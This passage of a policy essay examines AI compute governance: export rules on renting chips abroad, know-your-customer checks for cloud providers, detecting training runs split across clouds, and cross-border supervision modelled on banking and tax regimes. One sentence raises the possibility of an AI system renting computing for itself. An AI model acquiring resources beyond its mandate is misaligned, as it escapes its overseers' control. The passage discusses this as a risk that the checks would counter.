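BIS claims that its 2023 rule already covered many rentals, based on the rule's words "for an entity". In the preamble to the new rule, it interprets these words to include chips whose "exclusive or primary" remote user was a restricted-country company. It counts a company as the primary user if it uses more than half of the data centre's total computing power. BIS says the 2023 rule has "never been limited" to companies that received the chips themselves, and that companies that broke it should report their own violations.

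This may be consistent with the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which said that renting out computing power was not an export. BIS can accept that and still say that shipping 2,000 chips to Singapore was an export, and that the chips were, in a natural sense of the word, "for" the Chinese company that had agreed to use all of them.

The 50% figure is much harder to find in it. A supplier reading "for an entity" in 2024 could have guessed that a customer using all of a data centre mattered, but had no reason to put the threshold at half. It also had no particular reason to ask about its customers' customers. Morrison Foerster, a law firm whose clients may have to decide whether to report themselves, calls the agency's claims about past deployments "contestable". A civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million on a $100 million sale.

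If INF Tech was the main user of the Indonesian data centre where it rented chips, BIS could now say that the sale of the servers needed a licence. If it used a small part of a much larger facility, the older rule wouldn't apply even on BIS's interpretation. This doesn't mean BIS has found a violation.

The 2023 rule and the new rule also cover different rentals. If a Chinese company rents 300 of the 500 H100s in a small data centre, it is the main user, so the 2023 rule applies on BIS's reading. The new rule doesn't, because 300 chips are well below its threshold. If the company rents 2,000 chips in a data centre with 50,000, only the new rule applies. BIS probably needs both rules. Without the 2023 rule, a Chinese company could have many small data centres built for it, and without the new rule, it could rent a large minority share of a very big data centre.

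### Objections and early effects

BIS (2026) says the rule brings protection against remote access closer to the existing controls on physical shipments, and stops companies from getting around those controls through data centres in third countries. A company can indeed train a model on chips it doesn't own. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, welcomed the closing of "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). But if BIS is right about its 2023 rule, part of the loophole never existed.

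The government seems to have been divided over the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual for an agency to say about its own work. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement within the administration over whether to have the rule at all.

The main practical objection is the amount of checking. A company selling servers has to find out who rents them, who owns those customers and sometimes who they are training models for, and the data centre may consider all of this confidential. Holland & Knight expect a significant burden throughout the supply chain. Morrison Foerster suggest that companies use the comment period to address the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites.

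There is a case for a higher threshold, since 758 H100s can't train a leading model in any useful time and many companies rent that many for ordinary work. But the rule may not add together a customer's rentals from unrelated clouds, and a low threshold per cloud partly makes up for this. A customer would need at least 14 unrelated clouds to assemble 10,000 H100s while staying below 12,000,000 TPP at each. At the AI Diffusion Rule's figure, six would be enough. If BIS found a reliable way to add up rentals across clouds, it could raise the threshold without weakening the rule much.

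The rule is also hard to reconcile with American policy on direct sales to China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows licences for some sales there of chips such as Nvidia's H200. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half the number that customers receive for use in the United States, and the buyer has to screen for unauthorised remote users. (This limit is separate from the 50% test for a data centre's main user.) A Chinese company might therefore have 2,000 H200s in Shanghai with American permission while a cloud in Malaysia needs a separate licence to rent it 758 more. BIS reviews both kinds of licence case by case, so it could make its decisions consistent, but the Institute for Security and Technology thinks the H200 policy already creates ambiguity and enforcement problems.

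The first estimates of the commercial effect come from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary from 5 December, says the firm had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Not all of it is necessarily lost, because delayed business may come back if BIS grants the licences. SemiAnalysis also claims that restricted Nvidia chips requiring more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. If that is roughly right, Chinese companies have had a large alternative to renting, and the rule could make smuggled chips more valuable.

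SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may now train their models at home and run the finished ones overseas. Inference above the threshold also needs a licence. But copies of a finished model don't have to exchange updates, so a developer can serve customers in many countries from separate groups of far fewer than 758 chips.

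## Checking who is renting the computers

BIS's November rule, like any limit on training compute, works only if someone finds out who is renting the chips and what for. The cloud company is in a good position to do this, because it signs the contract and can switch the machines off. Banks have had to make similar checks on their customers for decades, and most proposals for cloud companies borrow from that system.

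### How banks check their customers

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a bank to find out who its customers are. When a trading company applies for an account, for example, the bank checks the company's registration documents against official registers and looks for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company. Once the account is open, the bank watches for payments that don't fit what the company said about its business, and reports suspicious ones to the government. If the customer seems risky, the bank makes more enquiries.

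Finding the beneficial owner is often the hardest part, because people can hide behind a shell company that has no business of its own. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) gives the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner as anyone who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25% of it. If five partners own 20% each, none of them owns enough to qualify, but a partner who runs the company qualifies through control. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of owners would make shell companies less useful, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from it.

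According to Egan and Heim, regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules for banks between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp increase in reports, and to more attempts by customers to avoid them. Compliance has since become expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide.

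### A scheme for cloud companies

Under Egan and Heim's version for compute providers, the full check would apply only to customers whose total use reached a threshold. They suggested setting it at the amount of computing used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. Only a handful of models had used that much in 2023, so most customers would fall below it. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so a customer on that scale could afford to comply. The government would review the threshold regularly.

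A provider can't always tell in advance who will reach the threshold. A customer that needs thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with the sales team, which gives the provider time to make its checks. For other customers, the provider would keep a running total of chip-hours, with warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached 100% without completing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because they think nearly everyone uses either far less than the threshold or far more.

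The provider would record the company's name, registration and directors, and the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of its beneficial owners. It would also ask in general terms what the computing was for and, where relevant, who was subletting it. It would then watch for changes, such as a customer that said it was running a finished model but seemed to be training a new one. Requiring a real legal entity behind each large account would also make it harder for an AI system to rent computers for itself, a possibility that Egan and Heim raise in a footnote.

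Providers would report customers to a new unit in the US Commerce Department, but only those that matched a "high-risk" profile. Such a customer might be on a sanctions list, have strong ties to a country of concern, be unable to explain its funding, or want far more computing than the leading models use. Heim and colleagues would often have providers keep the records themselves and hand them over only when legally required, for example by a warrant. That gives customers more privacy, but it wouldn't help a regulator find a run split between two clouds, because neither cloud would have much reason to be suspicious and the regulator wouldn't know to ask for the records.

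Cutting off a customer is easy, since providers already do it to people who break their terms of service. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could also refuse to start a large run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. The provider could slow a suspicious job instead of stopping it. At present, it can't block one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. Stopping the wrong run could cost a developer millions of dollars, so a fair scheme would need a quick appeal, which Heim and colleagues include in their outline.

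### What American law requires

Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed in January 2021, was aimed at foreign hackers who were renting American servers. It told the Commerce Department to make providers of "infrastructure as a service" (rented computing that customers can use as they like) verify and record who their foreign customers were. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added the duty to report foreign customers that trained very large models.

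In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out both orders. According to Heim and colleagues, it would have required American cloud providers to run an identification programme for all foreign customers, however little computing they used, and to take a risk-based approach to verifying them and their beneficial owners. Foreign resellers would have had the same duty. Without that duty, a company in Singapore could buy computing wholesale from an American provider and sell it to anyone, and the provider would have a record only of the reseller.

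The scheme would have let the government make a provider limit or close an account, or stop serving a whole country, but only where there was a pattern of using American clouds for cyberattacks. The government couldn't have stopped a foreign customer from training a model just because the model might later be dangerous. The scheme didn't cover American customers. A presidential advisory committee had already criticised the plan to check every foreign customer, saying it would do little against hackers and would harm privacy and American competitiveness.

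The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have finished the rule. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, which removed the basis for reporting training runs, but he left his own 2021 order in place. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that cloud providers still had no binding duty to verify who their customers are or to share that information with the government. It thinks providers probably know a fair amount about their largest customers anyway, but doesn't consider this a substitute for a formal system.

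BIS's November rule addresses customer checks indirectly, by requiring data centres abroad to explain their checks to suppliers if they want more advanced chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the Senate had not passed, could go further. According to the Carnegie Endowment, if BIS used the powers the bill would give it, cloud companies would have to verify that buyers and end users were either unrestricted or licensed.

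Some of the most detailed conditions apply to data centres in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule that allows some sales of H200 chips there, requires an exporter seeking case-by-case review to provide:

- a description of the buyer's KYC procedures, which must keep military, intelligence and blacklisted users from reaching the chips remotely;
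- a list of the intended remote customers that are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or have their ultimate parent there;
- confirmation that, if the buyer rents out the chips, neither it nor its customers will pass on weights trained on them to anyone the licence doesn't disclose, or without permission from BIS.

These conditions have no minimum usage, so they apply even to a customer that rents one chip. Taken literally, the condition on weights would also prevent customers from openly publishing, as many Chinese developers do, the models they train on the chips. BIS says it will routinely check that what exporters submit is accurate. But American officials can't inspect a data centre in Shanghai without China's permission, and the exporter gets most of this information from the buyer, who wants the export approved.

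### Duties in other countries

India's rules on identifying cloud customers are broader than those of the United States. In April 2022 its computer security agency, CERT-In, ordered data centres and cloud companies to record their customers' verified names and addresses, ownership, and reasons for hiring the service. Providers must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves. The order is meant to help investigators after a cyberattack, so it doesn't set a threshold for AI training or require providers to report large runs. An Indian regulator that already suspected a training run had been split up could request these records, and they would be useful.

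Heim and colleagues mention an EU energy rule that requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their power use and how much data goes in and out. That is enough power for roughly 380 H100s, so the rule should cover any site that matters for large-scale training. The reports can show that a data centre is busy, but not who is using it. Malaysia's planned disclosures on chip imports and power use would have the same limitation.

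### What each cloud can see

Suppose countries C and D both adopted Egan and Heim's scheme with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The contractor in country B rents 28,000 chips in C and 20,000 in D for 72 days, and the chips together perform 1.2×10^26 operations. Both clouds check the contractor's registration and identify its owners, but this doesn't lead them to the firm in country A, because the firm is a client and owns no part of the contractor. A bank has the same difficulty with a law firm's client account, where the money belongs to people who aren't the bank's customers. The clouds would have to ask the contractor whom the work was for, and it might have promised its client not to say.

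| Information | Cloud in country C | Cloud in country D | If both report to one regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account holder | The contractor | The contractor | The same company appears twice |
| Chips and time | 28,000 for 72 days | 20,000 for 72 days | 48,000 for 72 days |
| Estimated computing | 7×10^25 | 5×10^25 | 1.2×10^26 |
| Network traffic | Amounts, times and outside addresses | Amounts, times and outside addresses | Flows that may match |
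| Firm in country A | Only if the contractor names it | Only if the contractor names it | Only if one of the clouds recorded it |
| Whether both shares went into one model | Unknown | Unknown | Likely, if the traffic matches |

The contractor would reach 70% of the threshold in C and 50% in D, so both clouds would get the 50% warning but not the next one. If the computing were spread evenly over the 72 days, the run would cross 10^26 on day 60, but the warning in D would come on day 72, as training finished. Clouds that shared only their warnings would discover the run too late to act. If they shared large orders when the customer signed the contract, they would see both blocks of chips before the run began.

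The clouds could also count the most computation a customer's chips could do, instead of estimating how much they did. At full speed, the chips in each country could perform more than 10^26 operations in 72 days, so this method would require a full check at both clouds from the start. It would also apply to customers that never trained anything large. Here that would mean some unnecessary paperwork, but it would be a serious fault in a law that imposed safety duties on everyone above the threshold.

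### What the law lets clouds share

The simplest way to find the contractor is to compare the company registration numbers in the two clouds' files. If the contractor had used a separate subsidiary for each cloud, the regulator would have to compare beneficial owners instead. If the firm in country A had hired two unrelated contractors, only the firm's own name would connect them. A match doesn't prove that the company was training one model, but it gives the regulator a reason to ask.

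The clouds could identify shared customers without exchanging complete customer lists. Egan and Heim mention private set intersection, a cryptographic method that reveals only the entries two parties' lists have in common. Each cloud would learn that the contractor was also the other's customer, but nothing about anyone else's account.

Competition law could still be a problem. Clouds that know which customers their rivals serve, and how much those customers buy, could use that information to keep prices up or divide the market. Egan and Heim take some comfort from a statement by the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing information on cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. But sharing a list of a company's largest customers gives rivals information about its sales, which sharing a warning about malicious software usually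 doesn't. Egan and Heim would like the government to publish guidance, and think Congress may need to give the clouds legal protection. American banks already have such protection under section 314(b) of the PATRIOT Act, which lets them share information about suspected money laundering without being sued for it.

If cloud providers reported to a regulator instead of to each other, they would not learn about each other's customers, which would remove much of the competition problem.

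Heim and colleagues point out that the EU's data protection rules protect people and put far fewer limits on information about companies. The contractor's chip-hours aren't personal data, but its owners' home addresses are. A regulator could therefore start with company numbers and usage, and ask for details about owners only where it found a match. Sending those details abroad is harder, because the EU's Court of Justice has twice struck down arrangements for transferring personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that American clouds could instead report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would pass on an agreed part of the information.

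A cloud that has promised confidentiality can't volunteer its customer's records to a rival, though contracts normally allow disclosures that the law requires. A legal duty to report would therefore work where a voluntary scheme would not. But if country C forbade its companies to give such records to foreign authorities, the regulator in D would still see only 5×10^25 operations.

### Whether clouds can detect a divided run

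Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, conclude that detection would probably work. They consider a developer that trains a model in stages at different clouds, one that uses several clouds at once, as the contractor does, and one that disguises training as something else. Their method compares records within a job and across jobs and providers. It relies on five assumptions:

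- fewer than ten clouds are able to run the training of a leading model;
- clouds can record the hardware, duration and network traffic of each job without seeing the customer's code or data;
- clouds know who their customers are;
- they report large jobs to each other or to a central body, possibly using code numbers instead of names;
- the developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

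The last assumption reflects a modest goal, because Seferis and Fist accept that nobody can make secret training impossible. They would count it as a success if a developer could hide a run only by stretching it to three years or more, since the resulting model would by then be behind the leading ones.

The number of clouds matters because it limits how finely a developer can divide the work. If nine clouds shared the contractor's run, at least one of them would perform more than 1.3×10^25 operations, so a duty to report jobs above 10^25 would always catch part of it. Heim and colleagues make a similar argument about the threshold itself. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much computing as the last, so a developer would need more than ten clouds to keep every part below a threshold set just above current models. This argument holds up well for very large runs, but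 the contractor needed only two clouds because its run was just 20% over the threshold.

There may also be ten or more clouds to choose from. Seferis and Fist count only providers that could train a leading model, but a smaller provider can still supply a tenth of the chips. Many smaller firms now rent out chips, and DiLoCo and similar methods have made it easier to combine their chips.

The assumption about reporting is the least realistic today. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that only parts of such a system exist, and that a full one would require the United States, the EU and China to coordinate. So they make a reasonable case that the technical part would work if governments built the rest. Kryś and colleagues are more cautious about the technical part, because they think developers could probably mask communication between sites.

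Cloud providers can usually tell training from other work by how the chips behave, but much less reliably when a customer disguises it. The classifier in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) was right 98.2% of the time overall, but 43–87% on the hardest unfamiliar cases.

GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* describes a less obvious tactic that monitoring use below the threshold could also expose. A company can rent computing abroad for many small, ordinary jobs, which frees its own chips at home for training. Adding up the rented jobs would not reveal the training run, because none of them would be part of it.

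Payments may be easier to trace than computing. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes financial and procurement records as very well suited to uncovering distributed training, and suggests audits of organisations suspected of hiding purchases. The contractor has to pay both clouds, however it divides the run, and the firm in country A has to pay the contractor. An auditor with access to the contractor's bank records could therefore find the client that neither cloud knew about.

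### False alarms

Banks' experience suggests that most alerts would come to nothing. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, found that 19 institutions had reviewed about 16 million alerts in the previous year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, or one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of those reports led to a follow-up enquiry from law enforcement. The trade group was arguing for changes to the rules, and investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, so the 4% probably understates how useful the reports are. Even so, banks clearly review many alerts for each report that anyone acts on.

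A cloud would have far fewer customers to check than a bank does. Suppose 500 customers rent enough chips to train a large model, and five of them are secretly doing so. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training in its main test. At that rate, the cloud would get about 15 false alarms and five real ones. Three-quarters of the alarms would be wrong, but a small team could investigate all 20 properly, which no bank could do with millions of alerts.

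Each false alarm could do more harm, though, especially if the provider stopped the job before investigating. Heim and colleagues worry that even a 5% error rate may be too high when the result is a report to a regulator, and recommend that the provider first ask the customer for an explanation. In banking, too, a lower threshold produces more reports without necessarily producing more useful ones. A regulator that wanted a report on every job above 10^25 FLOP would need enough staff to read the reports.

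### Cost, privacy and relocation

Egan and Heim argue that the cost would be bearable because the scheme would affect only a few customers of a few rich companies, such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon. But a regulator that wants to find split training runs needs reports from small clouds too, which have fewer customers to spread the cost over. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that extra requirements could keep smaller firms out of the market and give the largest clouds even more power. They suggest public standards and free software to make compliance easier.

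A better approach is to check most accounts less thoroughly. Egan and Heim propose a light identity check for everyone and a thorough one above the threshold. A small cloud could then send the regulator a customer's company number and the quantity of chips rented. The regulator could do the matching and request a full check when it found something, so the small cloud would not need its own investigators.

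Providers already keep the basic records for billing, so the privacy objection is weaker against keeping them than against what governments might do with them. A developer's chip orders can reveal when it is preparing a new model, and a government might pass that information to a favoured competitor. Heim and colleagues note that a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist the country's intelligence services, and that in 2022 the US government used its surveillance powers to order Microsoft to give it access to more than 42,000 accounts. Their proposed safeguards include confidential computing, in which the hardware lets a customer prove one fact about a job, such as how much computing it used, while hiding everything else. In 2024 they thought this still needed to be shown to work in everyday use.

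Customers could also switch to providers in countries with looser checks. Egan and Heim concede that this would happen to some extent if the United States acted alone, and would weaken its cloud companies over time. The Carnegie Endowment describes a related argument for leaving cloud access unregulated, that when Chinese companies rent American computing, the US government can see what they are doing and has leverage over them. This is a good argument against banning these customers outright, but it supports a light KYC scheme better than it supports having none, because the government can see little if nobody has verified who the customers are.

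Moving to a country with lax rules is less attractive while advanced chips are scarce and the United States can influence who gets them, because a data centre there still needs a chip supplier. This deterrent weakens as other countries build their own chips, and some governments may advertise weak supervision to attract business, much as Ireland used low taxes.

### Chips that developers own

KYC rules don't cover a company that trains on its own machines, because there is no customer to check. Heim and colleagues propose extending a cloud provider's duties to such companies, which would formally close the gap but leave each company reporting on itself. A cloud provider that has invested in its customer, as Amazon has in Anthropic and Microsoft has in OpenAI, has a milder conflict of interest, because both companies gain if the model is finished quickly. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower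 schemes, direct inspections and, where these incentives are strongest, limits on the partnerships.

The regulator would also need evidence that didn't come from the company. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of advanced chip sales, which would show who owned enough chips to train a large model. The regulator could then measure a site's electricity use. In simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), a simple meter detected at least 96% of the training runs that the operator didn't try to hide.

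## Joint supervision across borders

A power meter in country C can show that somebody is training a model there, but not that the same model is also being trained in country D. To learn that, the authorities in C and D have to compare what they know, and somebody has to be responsible for acting on the result.

### What to share, and who would lead

Four kinds of information would let them see the contractor's run as a whole:

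| Information | Who has it | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identities | Both clouds; the contractor, for its client | One contractor rents in C and D, and works for the firm in A |
| Compute totals | The contractor; the clouds can estimate their shares | 7×10^25 and 5×10^25 FLOP add up to 1.2×10^26 |
| Chip locations | Chip sellers and data centre operators | Whether the 48,000 chips are where the clouds claim, and whether anyone has chips they haven't declared |
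| Incident reports | The contractor, the firm, their testers and any victims | Whether a fault that appears in one country also affects copies of the model elsewhere |

Authorities don't need the model's code or its training data for any of this. They could start with company numbers, chip counts and dates, as a regulator matching two clouds' records would, but they would also need the client's company number. Incident reports have to be shared faster and with more countries, because the victims may live in a country that had no part in the training.

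The authority in country A is best placed to lead, since the firm there ordered the model and will decide whether to release it. Country B has authority over the contractor, but the contractor matters much less once it has delivered the weights. The country with the most chips would be a poor choice because the contractor could change which country that is. It rents 28,000 chips in C and 20,000 in D, so it would only have to move 5,000 chips' worth of work from C to D. The other countries would still need a way to act if A did nothing.

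### Supervising a bank as one group

Bank supervisors faced this problem with the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). It had a holding company in Luxembourg, main banks in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, managers in London and offices in about 70 countries. Luxembourg was formally responsible for the group, although almost all its business was elsewhere. Regulators from several countries began pooling information in the late 1980s, but none could see the whole bank, and its managers hid huge losses by moving them between its parts. Regulators closed BCCI in July 1991, when it owed billions of dollars more than it had.

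The Basle Committee, a group of banking supervisors from leading economies, had published principles for sharing this work in 1975. The Basle Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992) describes them as recommended guidelines, which members promised to work towards "according to the means available to them". After BCCI, the committee adopted four firmer standards:

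1. A capable authority in the bank's home country supervises the whole group, using its combined accounts.
2. The home country and the host country must both agree before the bank opens an office abroad.
3. The home authority has a right to information from the bank's foreign offices.
4. If a host country finds that any of this is missing, it can restrict the bank or keep it out.

The fourth standard makes the others enforceable. The committee can't make a country supervise its banks properly, but a host country can refuse to admit banks from a country that doesn't.

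The law article *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992) argued that the standards left gaps through which banks could avoid regulation. The Basle Committee (1996) later published 29 recommendations, drawn up with supervisors from offshore financial centres, for overcoming the problems supervisors had met in putting the standards into practice.

Cooperation between supervisors seems to help. Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner studied agreements signed by 93 countries and found that cooperation generally made banks more stable. The effect was stronger for smaller international banks, and where supervisors were strict and had good information. One reason the largest groups may not benefit, according to Wagner (2023), is that a bank can move its risks to country C if countries A and B cooperate.

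In *Supervisory cooperation and regulatory arbitrage* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2025), the same economists tested this idea with data on 268 agreements. They report that banking groups did shift lending and risk to subsidiaries in countries outside the agreements. On average, this distorted a country's foreign lending by 21%.

An agreement between only two countries could likewise push AI training into other countries. It would reveal the contractor's run, but the next contractor would rent from a cloud in a fifth country. A training run is also easier to move than a bank's business, because it needs chips and a good connection but no local borrowers or depositors.

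The banking model also relies on common ownership. The firm in country A doesn't own the contractor, and the contractor doesn't own the clouds, so supervising each corporate group as a whole would still leave the training run split four ways. A lead authority for AI would have to start from the model and trace everyone who trained it or supplied computing for it, including companies connected only by contract.

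### Reviewing and listing countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering. More than 200 countries and territories have agreed to follow its 40 recommendations and to let officials from elsewhere review how well they do so, even though the recommendations aren't a treaty and the FATF can't fine a country that ignores them.

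The reviewers read a country's laws, then visit to check whether the laws work, for example whether banks report suspicious payments and whether the police can discover who owns a company. A country with serious weaknesses can end up on a public "grey list", with an agreed plan for fixing them. Other countries are asked to protect themselves when dealing with countries on a much shorter "black list", which has included North Korea and Iran for years.

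The grey list hurts countries because it makes foreign banks and investors wary. Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The reviews have also changed laws. By the FATF's own count in 2022, 76% of countries had satisfactorily written its recommendations into their laws and regulations, up from 36% in 2012. Countries were much worse at putting the recommendations into practice. For example, about half had adequate laws for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% were doing it effectively.

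Peer review would suit the checks that clouds make on their customers, where law and practice are also likely to differ. A visiting official could ask the cloud in country D for its file on the contractor and see whether it named the firm in country A. Pressure on a country that supervises its clouds badly would have to come through the supply of chips, since banks have no particular reason to worry about its data centres.

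The United States already has its own list of five countries for which BIS requires a licence for advanced chips because of the risk of diversion. Listed countries might accept a FATF-style list more readily, because it would have reviewers from several countries and an agreed way to get off it. But the reviewers would probably be more lenient with powerful countries. The FATF has never put the United States on its grey list, even though its 2016 review gave the country the lowest possible rating for its rules on company ownership.

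### Letting another country step in

The global minimum tax instead lets other countries act when one doesn't. More than 135 countries and territories agreed in 2021 that multinational groups with at least €750 million in annual revenue should pay at least 15% tax on their profits in each place they operate. A country can keep a lower rate, but others can then collect the difference.

A group that earns €100 million in a country where it pays 5% tax has a shortfall of 10 percentage points, or €10 million, ignoring an allowance for local staff and equipment. That country can collect this first, through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide the bill according to each one's share of the group's staff and physical property.

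A low-tax country therefore gains little by refusing to adopt the minimum tax, because the group pays anyway. Bermuda, which had no corporate income tax, introduced one of 15% for large groups from January 2025. The OECD, which ran the negotiations, used a model in 2024 to forecast that the minimum tax would raise an extra $155–192 billion a year worldwide. The first international returns weren't due until mid-2026, so there is little evidence yet of what the tax has raised.

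The tax also shows that a backstop is hard to use against a large country. The United States threatened retaliatory taxes, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the two rules that let other countries collect the shortfall. Those groups still owe any domestic top-up tax.

An AI version would give country A the first claim to supervise the firm's model. If A had no suitable law, B could step in, and then C and D. C and D could forbid their clouds to host the training run until somebody had reviewed it. Country A couldn't attract AI companies by staying out, because those companies would face a review anyway.

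But safety reviews are harder to hand over than tax bills. A tax office can work from accounts, and €10 million is worth the same whoever collects it. The authority in D can't test a finished model if the only copy is in A, and the four authorities might each demand a different test. The countries would have to agree that one adequate review counts everywhere.

### What exists for AI

California's SB 53 lets a developer follow a federal standard for reporting critical safety incidents instead of the state's own. The state's Office of Emergency Services must first designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. The developer can then declare that it will follow the designated standard, and failing to do so would violate SB 53. The federal standard doesn't have to require reports to California, so the state might not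 receive them. The provision doesn't cover foreign rules or the rest of SB 53.

No federal standard is an obvious candidate yet. In October 2026 President Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, named after his administration's preferred term for AI. The group says that reporting and fixing security incidents is a national security duty rather than a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which mentions no penalties or means of checking. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the group is considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days to make recommendations, which puts the deadline in early February 2027.

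In 2024, government institutes that test AI models formed an international network with ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Singapore but not China. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) considers the network one of the most tangible results of the international AI summits and would like to link it to the UN's scientific panel on AI. The institutes share testing methods and have run joint tests, but the network doesn't give them customer records or a right to examine anyone's model.

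Britain's AI Security Institute recently found that its access to unreleased American models depends heavily on the US government. According to a Telegraph report relayed by Rozen in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give the institute these models, but dropped the request in October 2026. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. He was confident that Britain would test the latest models, but said a country that relies on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

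Singapore and Malaysia impose legal duties on companies that move chips. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit, with at least 30 days' notice, to export high-performance American AI chips or send them through the country. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they deceived server suppliers about who would end up with the machines.

The two countries' investigations now overlap with an American one. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* reports that Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia were sent elsewhere, and that Malaysia is checking whether chips have left the country again. US Commerce Department agents and Singapore's police have also inspected the chip-rental company Megaspeed together. This comes closer to joint supervision than anything else here, but the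 officials were looking for diverted hardware, and neither a permit nor a shipping declaration shows who rents a chip after it arrives.

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026 they announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said either country could use the channel to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, also quotes him as expecting to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the talks in Shenzhen, while warning against illusions about the two countries' differences.

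The channel could carry valuable information in an emergency, but it wouldn't reveal the contractor's run. Nothing has gone wrong with that run, and the announced terms don't require either country to report training runs, cloud customers or chips.

Around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for more in an open letter that October. They want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with hacking abilities and to keep a registry, eventually public, of significant incidents (Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026)). A registry would let a third country notice that two incidents had the same cause, which a private warning from Washington to Beijing would not. Days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said the AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems.

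### Registering chips and checking their location

Authorities that shared compute totals would still need to know whether the totals were right. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the EU, the United States under President Biden's order, and Britain all relied on companies' own figures and had no independent technical means of verifying them.

With a chip register, the authorities in C and D could check whether the two clouds had enough chips for the run the contractor declared. The manufacturer would record each advanced chip's serial number and first buyer, and later owners would report when they sold or moved it. The countries would have to connect their registers, or a chip could disappear from one without appearing in another.

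Location checks would help to keep such a register honest. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time / 2

A reply that arrives in 10 milliseconds came from no more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the trusted computer is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. A disconnected chip doesn't reply at all, and somebody who extracted a chip's key could answer from elsewhere.

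The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. In November 2026 The Korea Times listed chip tracking among the proposals senators were still considering. These checks would help against smuggling, but chips that a Chinese company rents in Indonesia would pass them, because the company doesn't need to move the chips.

Authorities could have each chip count its own operations, so that they wouldn't have to guess how heavily the chips had been used. They could then add up the counts from any number of clouds. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Nvidia's H100 already contains such counters, but they were designed to find faults, not to resist tampering. The paper cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. It argues that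 the meters needn't be tamper-proof, as long as an inspector could detect tampering. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

### A treaty that starts at 16 chips

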